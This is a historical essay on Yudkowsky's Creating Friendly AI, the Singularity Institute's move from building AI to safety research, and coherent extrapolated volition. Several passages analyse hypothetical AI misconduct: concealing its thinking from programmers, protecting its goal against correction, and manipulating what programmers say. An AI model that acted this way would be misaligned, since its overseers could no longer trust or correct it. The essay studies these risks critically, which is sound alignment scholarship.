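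He also assumed that people could not forcibly constrain an AI, which he called a "conservative" assumption in the engineer's sense. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, but the bridge's designer should assume ten times as much, most of it heavy lorries. Similarly, a designer of Friendly AI should assume that the machine reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes.

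Assuming that outside controls will fail is sensible when designing an AI's goals, since a design that works without those controls will also work with them. The assumption is less useful for deciding what other precautions to take. Outside controls might still contain a weaker AI long enough for people to notice a mistake, and people who assume the controls will fail have little reason to improve them.

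### Human motives in a machine

Yudkowsky thought people worried about the wrong dangers because they pictured a human mind inside the machine. To show how much they took for granted, he imagined somebody punching a young AI in the nose. A person would get angry and want to hit back, but the AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it already knew that people usually act for a reason, it might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself now and then. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that it and its attacker were opponents, as in chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back.

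Humans have the reflex because they evolved it, and Yudkowsky explained selfishness in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human goals centre on the person who has them, but a programmer would have to deliberately make an AI's goals centre on itself. He therefore dismissed the fear that an AI would come to resent its servitude and rebel. Resenting the tribal chief helped human ancestors get food and mates, but no similar selection pressure would have shaped an AI.

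An AI could still kill people without hating them. Yudkowsky described a traffic-control AI that runs over pedestrians to speed up the traffic because it has never considered that this is bad. He also argued that many goals would give a machine a reason to turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware. Even if the gain were tiny, a machine that placed no value on the present arrangement of that matter would have no reason to forgo it. This argument became much more prominent later in the decade.

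Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would not have human-like motives depends on programmers writing the mind themselves. A system that learns by imitating human writing could pick up retaliation from the examples, even without an evolutionary history. Yudkowsky came close to raising this problem in a footnote, but he did not design for it. He called it a genuine possibility that a fairly stupid AI would find the idea of punching back in human literature, and added that it might instead try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears.

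### One goal at the top

In the proposed goal system, the AI values only Friendliness for its own sake, which Yudkowsky called the supergoal. Everything else is a subgoal, valued only because the AI expects it to serve the supergoal. Suppose an outcome is worth 14.81 units to the AI, and some event has an 83 per cent chance of causing it. Other things being equal, the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29 units. If the outcome stops being desirable, or the AI discovers that the event does not lead to it, the event loses that value.

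In *Creating Friendly AI*, even self-improvement is valuable only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more for people. Yudkowsky warned against treating any such means as an end in itself. His example was much like the accident Bostrom described a year later, in which a machine destroys the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. Killing the person who asked for the solution would defeat the AI's purpose if it were solving the problem for that person, but not if the solution were an end in itself, because then nobody would need to receive it.

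Yudkowsky argued that the same system could learn without pain or pleasure. He imagined an AI that wants a loud noise and has noticed, during a storm, that thunder follows flashes of light. It assigns an 80 per cent probability to the theory that flashes cause noise, and expects a flash to work 95 per cent of the time if the theory is true. So it flashes its monitor. When nothing happens, its confidence in the theory falls to about 17 per cent, and after a second failure to about 1 per cent. The AI then stops, because another flash is not worth the small effort.

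People on the mailing lists had also asked whether such a machine would be too "utilitarian" to be curious. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers need only tell it that curiosity rarely leads to a discovery, but that such discoveries are very valuable. If they are 98 per cent sure of this and expect one discovery in a thousand tries, the AI would have to fail 6,086 times in a row before its confidence in the claim fell to 10 per cent.

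The system stops means from becoming ends, but it would pursue a mistaken supergoal as efficiently as a good one. Yudkowsky therefore needed a way for the AI to find out if its supergoal was wrong.

### Programmers as evidence

He began with simpler mistakes, those about means. A young AI would not know why curiosity or caution serves people, so the programmers would tell it, and it would treat what they typed as evidence. In his example, the AI starts out thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say so nine times out of ten if the claim is true, and only once in 10,000 times if it is false. When they do say so, its confidence rises to 99.9 per cent, mainly because it thinks they would hardly ever make the claim by mistake.

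An invented example shows how this would work as a correction. An AI gives 70 per cent to the claim that people want it to carry out some action, and a programmer says that they do not. If the AI thinks the programmer is right 95 per cent of the time, it would expect to hear "no" in 5 per cent of the cases where people want the action and 95 per cent of the cases where they don't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

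(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.035 / 0.32 ≈ 0.11.

The probability falls from 70 per cent to about 11. But if the AI thinks the programmer is right only half the time, it would expect to hear "no" equally often in both cases:

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

The probability stays at 70 per cent however often the programmer repeats the objection. An AI that thinks the programmer is right only 30 per cent of the time would treat the "no" as evidence that it was right, and its confidence would rise to about 84 per cent. Correction also has little effect on an AI that is already nearly certain. If it starts at 99.9 per cent and thinks the programmer is right 95 per cent of the time, its confidence falls only to about 98 per cent.

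It matters how the AI estimates the programmers' reliability, so Yudkowsky insisted that they never exaggerate. If one in five of the statements they label 99 per cent certain turns out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99" as "80", and adding emphasis will not help. He also admitted to "an unfortunate circularity", because the AI would learn partly from the programmers that it should believe the programmers. If it came to think their statements worthless, they might be unable to change its mind by reassuring it.

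Yudkowsky answered that the AI can test how reliable the programmers are. This is a good answer for claims like the one about curiosity, since the AI can be curious and count its discoveries. It is much weaker for claims about what is good. The AI can check whether the programmers contradict themselves or later change their minds, but no experiment will give it an independent list of right answers to compare with theirs.

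### How the AI could question its own goal

Most machines with a goal would have a reason to protect it, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if someone replaces it. Yudkowsky listed this tendency among those that a designer should avoid. His remedy was "external reference semantics", under which the AI treats its current supergoal as an approximation, possibly a poor one, to something outside itself. The goal that the programmers wrote is then evidence of what they thought the goal should be, so the AI would have a reason to welcome a correction.

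The AI would also need some idea of what its goal approximates. Yudkowsky wanted it to learn how people reach moral conclusions, so that it could judge when they had reached one badly. If the goal simply approximated whatever the programmers say, the AI could succeed by controlling what they say.

He called the method "shaper/anchor semantics". Shapers are the principles by which people choose between moral views, such as consistency or freedom from obvious bias. Anchors are particular judgements, such as that a certain outcome is bad, which give the AI fixed points while it is still learning the principles. The programmers' motives also matter. If a programmer is secretly ashamed of something he has put into the goal system, that addition conflicts with what the programmers have told the AI about how to make good decisions, so the AI has grounds to doubt it.

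Some moral disagreements would turn out to be factual. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so an AI that understood this could find out which side is safer without having to choose between the parties. He conceded that he could not think of any interesting real dispute argued entirely in such terms.

"Causal validity semantics" extends this questioning to the AI's own code. The AI would model the process that created it and check whether each part of its goal system had come about for a good reason. A goal that resulted from a typing error, or from radiation flipping a bit in memory, would fail this test, and a goal that a programmer had added deliberately might fail too. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers could not give such an AI a craving for ice cream by adding it to the source code, unless typing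 "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the keyboard would have worked just as well.

With these methods he hoped to build an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, a perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself accordingly.

However, the AI would need some standard to tell good reasons from bad ones, and that standard would also come from the programmers. If they got it badly wrong, the AI could examine its goals carefully and still approve them all. Yudkowsky accepted that some such circularity might be unavoidable, and that the goal system as a whole would have to evaluate itself. He relied on a core, or "seed", of Friendliness sound enough to correct everything else. The design was therefore a way to repair many mistakes once the core was right, but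 he had much less to say about how anyone could tell whether it was right.

### Injunctions and early safeguards

Until the AI could be trusted to reason about such things, it would also need injunctions, which are rules it follows even when its own judgement suggests an exception. Yudkowsky compared them to the habit of leaving for the airport half an hour early. The extra time is usually wasted, but a traveller who recalculates the margin before each trip, while tempted to answer one more email, will eventually miss a flight.

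In *Creating Friendly AI*, an "ethical injunction" is a rule that allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason. The main example is that the AI should never try to conceal its actions or thinking from its programmers. If a young AI expects them to panic at its thoughts, those thoughts probably justify panic.

Yudkowsky thought the rule should lapse eventually, because a superintelligence might have a good reason to hide something, but that a young AI that decided it was already wise enough to drop the rule had probably gone wrong. He suggested letting the rule lapse once the AI was well past human intelligence. He argued that an AI would not flatter itself as people do, and so would not inflate its estimate of its own intelligence just because the rule was inconvenient. He conceded that an AI that had stopped being Friendly might disregard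 injunctions altogether.

Injunctions were therefore mainly a way for a Friendly AI to help its programmers guard against what it might become. Yudkowsky thought it would agree to this. If asked about another AI of the same design, it would say that the machine was new and untested and needed safeguards. Without a human's bias in its own favour, it should say the same about itself. Researchers later studied how to make an AI accept correction, a problem they called "corrigibility".

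He advised developers to add all these safeguards before they seemed necessary. He wanted them to "oversolve" the problem, and wrote that anyone who expects to succeed only narrowly will probably fail. Even a primitive AI with no apparent prospect of superintelligence should have a sketch of the full structure, with plain English comments explaining what the programmers meant and the note "In case of Singularity, break glass." A responsible builder should accept any resulting loss of efficiency.

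The reason for the advice is that a missing safeguard in a strong AI could be fatal, while unnecessary code in a weak one does little harm. It is less clear that the early versions would have been useful, because a note in plain English helps only an AI that already has the goal of learning what its programmers meant.

Yudkowsky expected some warning. He thought crashes and harmless blunders would come long before anything serious, and that there would be several dozen obvious, catastrophic failures of Friendliness before one that nobody noticed. He also described the opposite case, the Nightmare Scenario, in which an early error wrecks the goal system unnoticed and surfaces when the AI is clever enough to hide it from the programmers but not yet clever enough to look for such errors itself. This scenario fits his own conservative assumptions better, since he had told designers to assume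 that an unfriendly AI would probably succeed in hiding its thoughts.

### The Guidelines and the case against regulation

*Creating Friendly AI* was the background to a shorter document, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which contained the institute's recommendations to developers. Some covered features that an AI might soon need if its makers were to add the rest of the design later. Several dealt with how an AI should learn and revise its supergoal, and the fifth called for causal validity semantics.

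The institute did not want governments to enforce any of this. In the closing chapter on policy, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology altogether), and a plus sign beside selective support. He argued that any rules Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". He also argued that regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to be able to handle the problem.

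Yudkowsky may have been right about Congress in 2001, when hardly anyone could have said what a law on Friendly AI should require. His claim about the brightest researchers is harder to defend. Someone can be very good at making machines more intelligent and have no interest in making them safe, and a project that skips the safeguards may well finish first. Yudkowsky himself had little faith in other developers. He wrote that he wished he could honestly say nobody would be silly enough to breed AIs under conditions that reward self-serving beliefs.

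### Reception and objections

*Creating Friendly AI* opened with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and chief technology officer of the company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Drexler wrote that the institute had begun to fill in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Both men knew the field, but the institute chose the quotations. Drexler was also chairman of the Foresight Institute, whose gathering the founders had attended. Declan McCullagh wrote about the work for Wired News in April 2001 under the headline *Making HAL Your Pal*, a reference to the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

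The most systematic criticism came two years later from Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who posted it to SL4 and another mailing list. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected above all that the guidelines neglected politics. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the corporations and governments that owned them would decide what the AIs valued. These owners would choose profit or power, whatever their researchers preferred, unless a public movement forced the state to regulate them. Yudkowsky's argument about bright researchers does not meet this objection, because it relies on the assumption that the people who understand the problem also make the decisions.

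Hibbard also complained that the Guidelines did not define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI was supposed to work out the meanings, and that no programmer could write them down in advance. But the AI would have to start from some version of them that the programmers supplied.

Hibbard found the same problem in the document's definition of Friendliness. The definition required the AI to separate human minds into three layers: what all people share, what varies among them by degree, and what belongs to the individual personality. The AI would then work out what kind of altruism the first two layers supported. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could know people that well, so the definition offered no guidance during the years when the AI was still learning and depended most on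 its programmers' choices. This is his most serious objection to the technical design, because Yudkowsky himself thought that errors in the early goal system could be fatal.

Hibbard also objected that Bayesian reasoning is not enough to produce intelligence, which he said has to grow out of sensory experience and reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The later success of trained systems supports his view of how to build an AI. It doesn't affect the point about correction, because a trained system that gives its programmers' objections no weight would be just as hard to correct.

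Yudkowsky replied within a day, and a long argument followed on the lists. The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. Afterwards he still accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged that Yudkowsky's next proposal, later known as coherent extrapolated volition, no longer depended on the undefined words. He thought it still disregarded the politics of the period before the Singularity.

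Yudkowsky later disowned his early writing as obsolete. Burden and colleagues date that writing to before 2002, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*. Such a general disavowal doesn't show which of the paper's mechanisms he thought had failed. Its replacement dealt mainly with what a Friendly AI should be trying to do, which he had treated as secondary in 2001.

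## When the aim changed from building AI to making it safe

The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence and later turned to studying how to keep one from doing harm, but accounts differ on when. Burden and colleagues write that the date is unclear. A common account puts the change in 2005, the year the institute moved from the Atlanta area to California. MIRI's own history, written in 2024, puts it around 2003, and Yudkowsky remembers changing his mind in late 2002.

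Much of the disagreement comes from treating four changes as one:

- In 2000 and 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that people would have to design an AI's goals.
- In late 2002 or 2003 he gave up the intention to start programming the AI soon.
- In 2007, 2010 and 2013 the institute rewrote its stated purpose.
- From about 2011 it produced mathematical research that outsiders could check.

The move to California does not match any of these. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that the institute also gave talks on AI and existential risk in 2005, including one at Stanford University, so 2005 may simply be when more people noticed the concern.

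The first and last changes are fairly easy to date. Yudkowsky took up the design of the AI's goals between his plan of January 2000 and *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. MIRI's strategy for 2013 gives examples of the mathematical work, the earliest from 2011 (MIRI, 2013). An outsider can find a mistake in a proof without sharing the author's view of the future, which is much harder with a design for a mind that nobody has built.

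### The belief that a superintelligence would be good

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument he had made in 1997 for creating a superintelligence whatever the truth about morality. If nothing matters, no action is better than any other, so that possibility makes no difference to the choice. Let p be the probability that nothing matters, and let A and B be the values of two actions if something does. The advantage of the first action over the second is then

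p × 0 + (1 − p) × (A − B).

If there is any chance that life has a meaning, the action that would be better if it does is also better overall, so Yudkowsky could act as if it did. People had failed to agree on what the meaning was, and he concluded that they needed a superintelligence to find it. He reasoned that if the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do.

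The arithmetic is correct, although Yudkowsky points out that it works just as well if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero. The last step is wrong because it leaves out a third possibility, that people could have good reasons to go on living and the machine could have no interest in those reasons. In 1997 he had assumed that whatever people mean by "right" must compel any mind that understood it. But a machine could understand the word and use that knowledge only to predict people's behaviour.

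He also suspected at the time that morality was connected to consciousness, and consciousness to some undiscovered physics, so both seemed to be problems for a greater mind to solve. He now thinks he was planning around things he did not understand. He wrote this account from memory, refusing to reread his old work because he found it too painful. Still, the argument would explain why he wrote so little about the AI's goals in his January 2000 plan.

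Yudkowsky says he finally dropped the belief because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he explains that the story involved a physical effect that forces a certain outcome. If the effect guarantees outcome C, it must also bring about some B that leads to C, and some A that leads to B. The effect has no mind, but the result looks like planning. He had been thinking of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, and this third example made him look for what they had in common. He called it an optimisation process, meaning one that confines the future to a narrow region of what is possible.

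The word "goal" had led Yudkowsky to imagine a person who holds the goal and might reconsider it. An optimiser needs only a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a function that ranks the outcomes. That function could rank any outcome highest, including a universe full of paperclips. More intelligence would improve the model but would not by itself change the ranking. Yudkowsky concluded that his own early design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. Presumably a machine preparing for an unknown purpose would keep collecting things that are useful for any purpose.

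A commenter, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimiser in this sense, and that nobody had shown that minds that rewrite themselves tend to become optimisers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the description well, which is a good reason not to assume that every future AI will. But his old belief was that any superintelligence would find the right morality and follow it, and one possible exception is enough to refute that.

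### "I'm not ready to write code"

Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals, saw what they would have done, and knew he had to stop. He had long accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but had believed that if humanity survived long enough to create a superintelligence, things would turn out well. Even after he started working on Friendly AI, he had not really believed that it could fail.

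Yudkowsky now thought that being the most careful project in the world was no protection, because the problem does not get easier when competitors are careless. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that clever arguments for stepping on ground that might contain a landmine do not affect whether the mine is there. He thought he should have refused to go ahead until he knew the ground was safe.

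But this advice is good only if waiting is safe. Yudkowsky had originally argued for haste because a war fought with nanotechnology might come before AI, and he does not explain in the essay why he had stopped worrying about that. Other people could also build an AI while he waited. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a similar point in the comments under the essay. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the institute would probably not be first. He also thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things.

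Yudkowsky replied that there was only one problem, because designing a Friendly AI meant designing an AI after ruling out most possible designs as unstable, rather than adding friendliness as a separate part. Legg answered that, in that case, the institute was one small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in being first with a plan that did not lead to a good outcome. Legg and Nesov could both be right, and if so it would help to slow everyone down, which Yudkowsky did not propose in the essay.

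Stopping also lowered Yudkowsky's status. He wrote that the public and other researchers wanted to see code, or at least somebody who would write it as soon as the money arrived. If you said "I'm not ready to write code", your status dropped "like a depleted uranium balloon". In his view, people understood a researcher who claimed to know how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person, and one who worked on something narrower because he did not know how. But he thought they had no category for somebody who intended to build AGI and was still working out how.

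Ben Goertzel answered in the comments that the category was "theoretical AI research" and that a fair proportion of academics did it. He was probably right about universities, where a theorist can point to published papers. The institute was in a worse position because it had raised money to create an AI, and most of what it had to show was design documents that their author no longer believed in.

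### What Yudkowsky wrote at the time

Yudkowsky published these essays about six years after the events. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admitted that he was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One reader thought most of this had happened about a year earlier, and remembered intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. That reader may have been thinking of the decision to design the AI's goals, which dates from 2000 and 2001. Yudkowsky places his insight about optimisation after the April 2002 draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

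His mailing-list posts partly support his account. His August 2001 milestones and his February 2002 guess that Friendliness would be a tenth of the work suggest that he had not changed his mind by then, at least in public.

On 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote in a post that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He thought they would need at least $100 million a year and some way round the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration. Nobody was offering that, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", by which he meant that computers kept getting faster. He sounds as though he still felt hurried. A reader who later quoted the post under his essay asked whether he had written it before or after his change of mind, and the post itself does not show which.

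Yudkowsky's appeal for bright programmers in April 2003 suggests that he had not given up on building AI. But according to the timeline, he also planned to attract talented people with a book about rationality, which is too slow a way to recruit for someone who wants to start coding soon. The institute also cancelled Flare that year. All this is consistent with a change of aim in late 2002 or early 2003, but Yudkowsky did not announce one. His worry about status would explain why, but it could also explain his silence on almost any other subject.

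One of his recollections does not fit the documents well. He says that in 2001 he was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips, but he had already described almost the same outcome in *Creating Friendly AI*, with computing hardware in place of paperclips. Perhaps he first saw this as a possibility that a cautious designer should allow for, and only later came to believe that his own design would have caused it.

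### The stated purpose, 2000 to 2013

The timeline gives four versions of the institute's mission. The first comes from the annual tax forms on which American charities state their main purpose.

| First used | Wording | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Building the AI |
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Building the AI |
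| 2010 | "develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Theory, support for other researchers, and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013 | "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Research, raising awareness, advice and, "as necessary", building the AI |

The first version already includes the word "Friendly", so the forms do not show a change from ignoring safety to caring about it. They also do not prove that the founders were using the word in July 2000, because charities file the form after the year ends.

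The wording of the 2007 version hardly supports the timeline's description of it as a shift towards keeping AI in line with human values. "Safe, stable" replaced "Friendly", and "developing" replaced "create", but the institute was still supposed to build the AI. The larger change came in 2010, when theory was mentioned for the first time, along with a wider research community and the survival of humanity. That was about seven years after Yudkowsky says he stopped.

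The 2013 wording was a compromise that leaves open who will create the smarter-than-human intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI itself. They settled on a list of four activities, with building the machine last and only "as necessary". Over thirteen years, building the AI had gone from the institute's whole purpose to a last resort.

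### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

The institute does not seem to have simply stopped trying to build an AI in 2003. In September 2007 it made Goertzel its research director, and he had been trying to build general intelligence for years. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* describes him as responsible for the direction of the institute's research division. He had founded Webmind, a "thinking-machine company" with more than 120 employees. He also ran Novamente, which, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, was trying to create intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds.

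In July 2008 the institute and Novamente backed OpenCog, an open-source framework for building AGI that drew on Novamente's software. Different kinds of programs shared one store of knowledge, so each could use what the others found. One program might reason logically from uncertain facts while another tried many small procedures and kept the ones that worked. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported 11 interns on the project that summer. OpenCog resembled the open-source plan that Yudkowsky had abandoned in September 2000.

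Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but he disagreed with the institute about how dangerous it was to go ahead without a theory of Friendliness. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he said nobody had made a convincing case for the institute's claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without such a theory would very probably wipe out humanity. He thought researchers would learn more about the ethics of AI by building early, limited systems and studying how they behaved.

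His approach lets researchers check the theory against a limited system, but good behaviour in that system may not last once it can deceive the people studying it. *Creating Friendly AI* called this case the Nightmare Scenario. The institute was therefore funding the kind of project that Yudkowsky had decided in 2002 was too dangerous for him to start.

The arrangement seems to have lapsed without a public break. Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had wanted to fund Goertzel's work, left in early 2009. PolyU's *Ben Goertzel*, a speaker's biography from about that year, still gives Goertzel the title, and according to the timeline, OpenCog was central to his work for the institute until 2010. LessWrong's wiki page *Ben Goertzel* later listed him as an adviser who disagreed about the need for Friendly AI. Someone from the institute later played the episode down, saying that Goertzel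 had never received a salary and had long opposed its ideas. By one account, the institute had hoped that a professor and a software project would make it look more credible.

In 2007 and 2008 Yudkowsky, the institute's main researcher, thought that nobody was ready to write an AI, while its research director was in charge of writing one. Yudkowsky had changed his mind, but the institute did not adopt his new view as policy straight away.

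### How long the institute meant to build the machine itself

Yudkowsky had not given up the idea of building the AI eventually. In a video that went online in 2011, he said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that "someone" was the institute. In a conversation about strategy on 27 October 2013 with Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and others, he said he had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AGI project decades later and persuading it to use MIRI's results (MIRI, 2014). He wanted to gather people who would do the work themselves, though not necessarily at MIRI itself.

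By 2025 this was no longer common knowledge, even on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Wei Dai, who had first objected to the institute's plan in 2004, argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI was bad even if the technical problem turned out to be easy. He reasoned that a small team working quickly and in secret could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so it would have to leave the machine switched off or take a reckless risk. He compared this with cryptography, where researchers have found wrong assumptions in security proofs years after they were published. He also objected that success would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have agreed to, and that the plan encouraged others to join the race.

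Steven Byrnes replied that the plan could have all these faults and still be better than the alternatives. If somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, any other team would face the same hidden flaws and the same temptation to use its power. Wei Dai preferred to delay AI while raising human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos. Byrnes expected more geniuses to speed up dangerous research as well as safety research. The comparison depends largely on whether anyone could have delayed AI for the decades the embryos would have needed to grow up and become researchers.

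Wei Dai originally wrote that MIRI planned to build an AI "to take over the world", but he changed the wording after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he remembered it, they wanted to make progress on the technical problem, build up a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He thought it unlikely that they also planned to build such an AI themselves.

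The documents support Wei Dai for the period up to 2013, at least about Yudkowsky's intentions. Habryka's recollections mostly concern later years, for which there is less evidence. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered discussions of using a more limited AI for one drastic act, such as melting all the specialised chips that AI runs on, but was unsure how far MIRI expected to do this itself. Another commenter dated the move to a limited AI to around 2016. A chronology posted in the thread traced the idea to a page that Yudkowsky created in June 2015, but the chronology adds little independent support because an AI search tool had compiled it, partly from the same discussion. Wei Dai suggested that MIRI's staff had different plans, and that Yudkowsky was the most influential and the keenest to help build the machine.

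## The risk argument restated, 2004 to 2011

In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a new goal for Friendly AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Over the next seven years, he and others restated the case that an AI with carelessly chosen goals would be dangerous.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought that specifying any goal at all without accidentally killing everyone was harder than choosing the AI's purpose. For example, an AI that had learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought that keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory, though this problem later occupied the institute's mathematicians for years.

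He worried that people would enjoy arguing about the AI's purpose and neglect this harder problem. On the SL4 mailing list, he therefore charged people to speculate about what CEV would decide, but let them point out problems with the proposal for free. A $10 donation to the institute bought 48 hours of speculation, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity.

### What the AI would extrapolate

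Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred really wants box B. To find Fred's volition, the AI would start from a model of his mind and work out what he would choose under better conditions. Yudkowsky described these conditions, in terms he admitted were poetic, as those in which we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

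Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster would let him find a better plan that he would otherwise have needed another week to find. The condition about the people we wish we were deals with conflicts within one person. Fred might decide to murder Steve out of hatred but say that he is protecting others. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own, the extrapolated Fred would reject the murder. People also change one another's minds, so the AI would have to predict how they would develop together rather than how each would reason alone.

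Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI cannot tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred.

Coherence means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thought this might justify stopping people from destroying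 cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

Yudkowsky meant all this only as a starting point, which he called the "initial dynamic". The AI would ask what humanity wanted in place of CEV, and might then replace itself with a different AI or a constitution, or shut down. In a message to SL4, he explained that the collective volition would be the same function that decided what the AI's own code should be, not an outside authority for an independent AI to satisfy.

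### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid writing down one group's morality because any group's morality is probably wrong somewhere. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some present custom may look as bad to later generations. If the programmers fixed a list of principles, they would preserve such errors for ever. He also thought programmers were ordinary people who deserved no more say than anyone else.

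To test this, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of ruining the future. Neither he nor they could be expected to follow advice to adopt the other's values, but both might accept advice to distrust their present judgement and extrapolate what all of humanity would want if it were wiser. The argument works only for people who already doubt their own judgement. Even the imagined programmers agree partly because they expect a wiser humanity to turn to Islam. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether two equally cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

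The AI would begin with the people alive at the time, who could then decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Someone who thinks animals matter regardless of what people believe would see them protected only if enough extrapolated humans agreed. Yudkowsky conceded the general point, writing that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

One reader was disturbed that a majority could override individual rights. Yudkowsky had already raised this possibility, imagining that 80 per cent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation and voted to exclude everyone else. He replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. He expected the successor to CEV to include a bill of rights, but thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself,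 he would get at least three wrong.

Yudkowsky argued against giving each person's wishes authority over that person alone. A collective system could later replace itself with an individual one, he wrote, but an individual system could not revise the rules under which people affect one another. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's own mind might turn the infant into something other than an adult human, because a six-month-old does not want to become one.

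Yudkowsky's safeguard against a terrible result was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. The judge could still make a moral error by rejecting a good future that horrified them, just as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. Yudkowsky was unsure whether his theory would require a judge at all.

### If the wishes do not agree, or nobody can compute them

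According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the main problems with the proposal are that it would be extremely difficult to implement and that human values might not converge. Yudkowsky expected some convergence because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or on impulses people would rather not have. He also argued that the wishes of people who love everyone add up, while hatreds tend to cancel out because enemies want opposite things.

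That is a reason to expect agreement against cruelty, but a much weaker reason to expect agreement on anything detailed, because kind and well-informed people could still rank liberty and equality differently. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop visibly and safely if it found too little coherence, rather than force an answer. He would let it try extrapolating further or applying the steps in a different order. He thought the programmers might try perhaps three versions of the whole scheme, but that going through sixteen to find a result they liked would be rigging the outcome.

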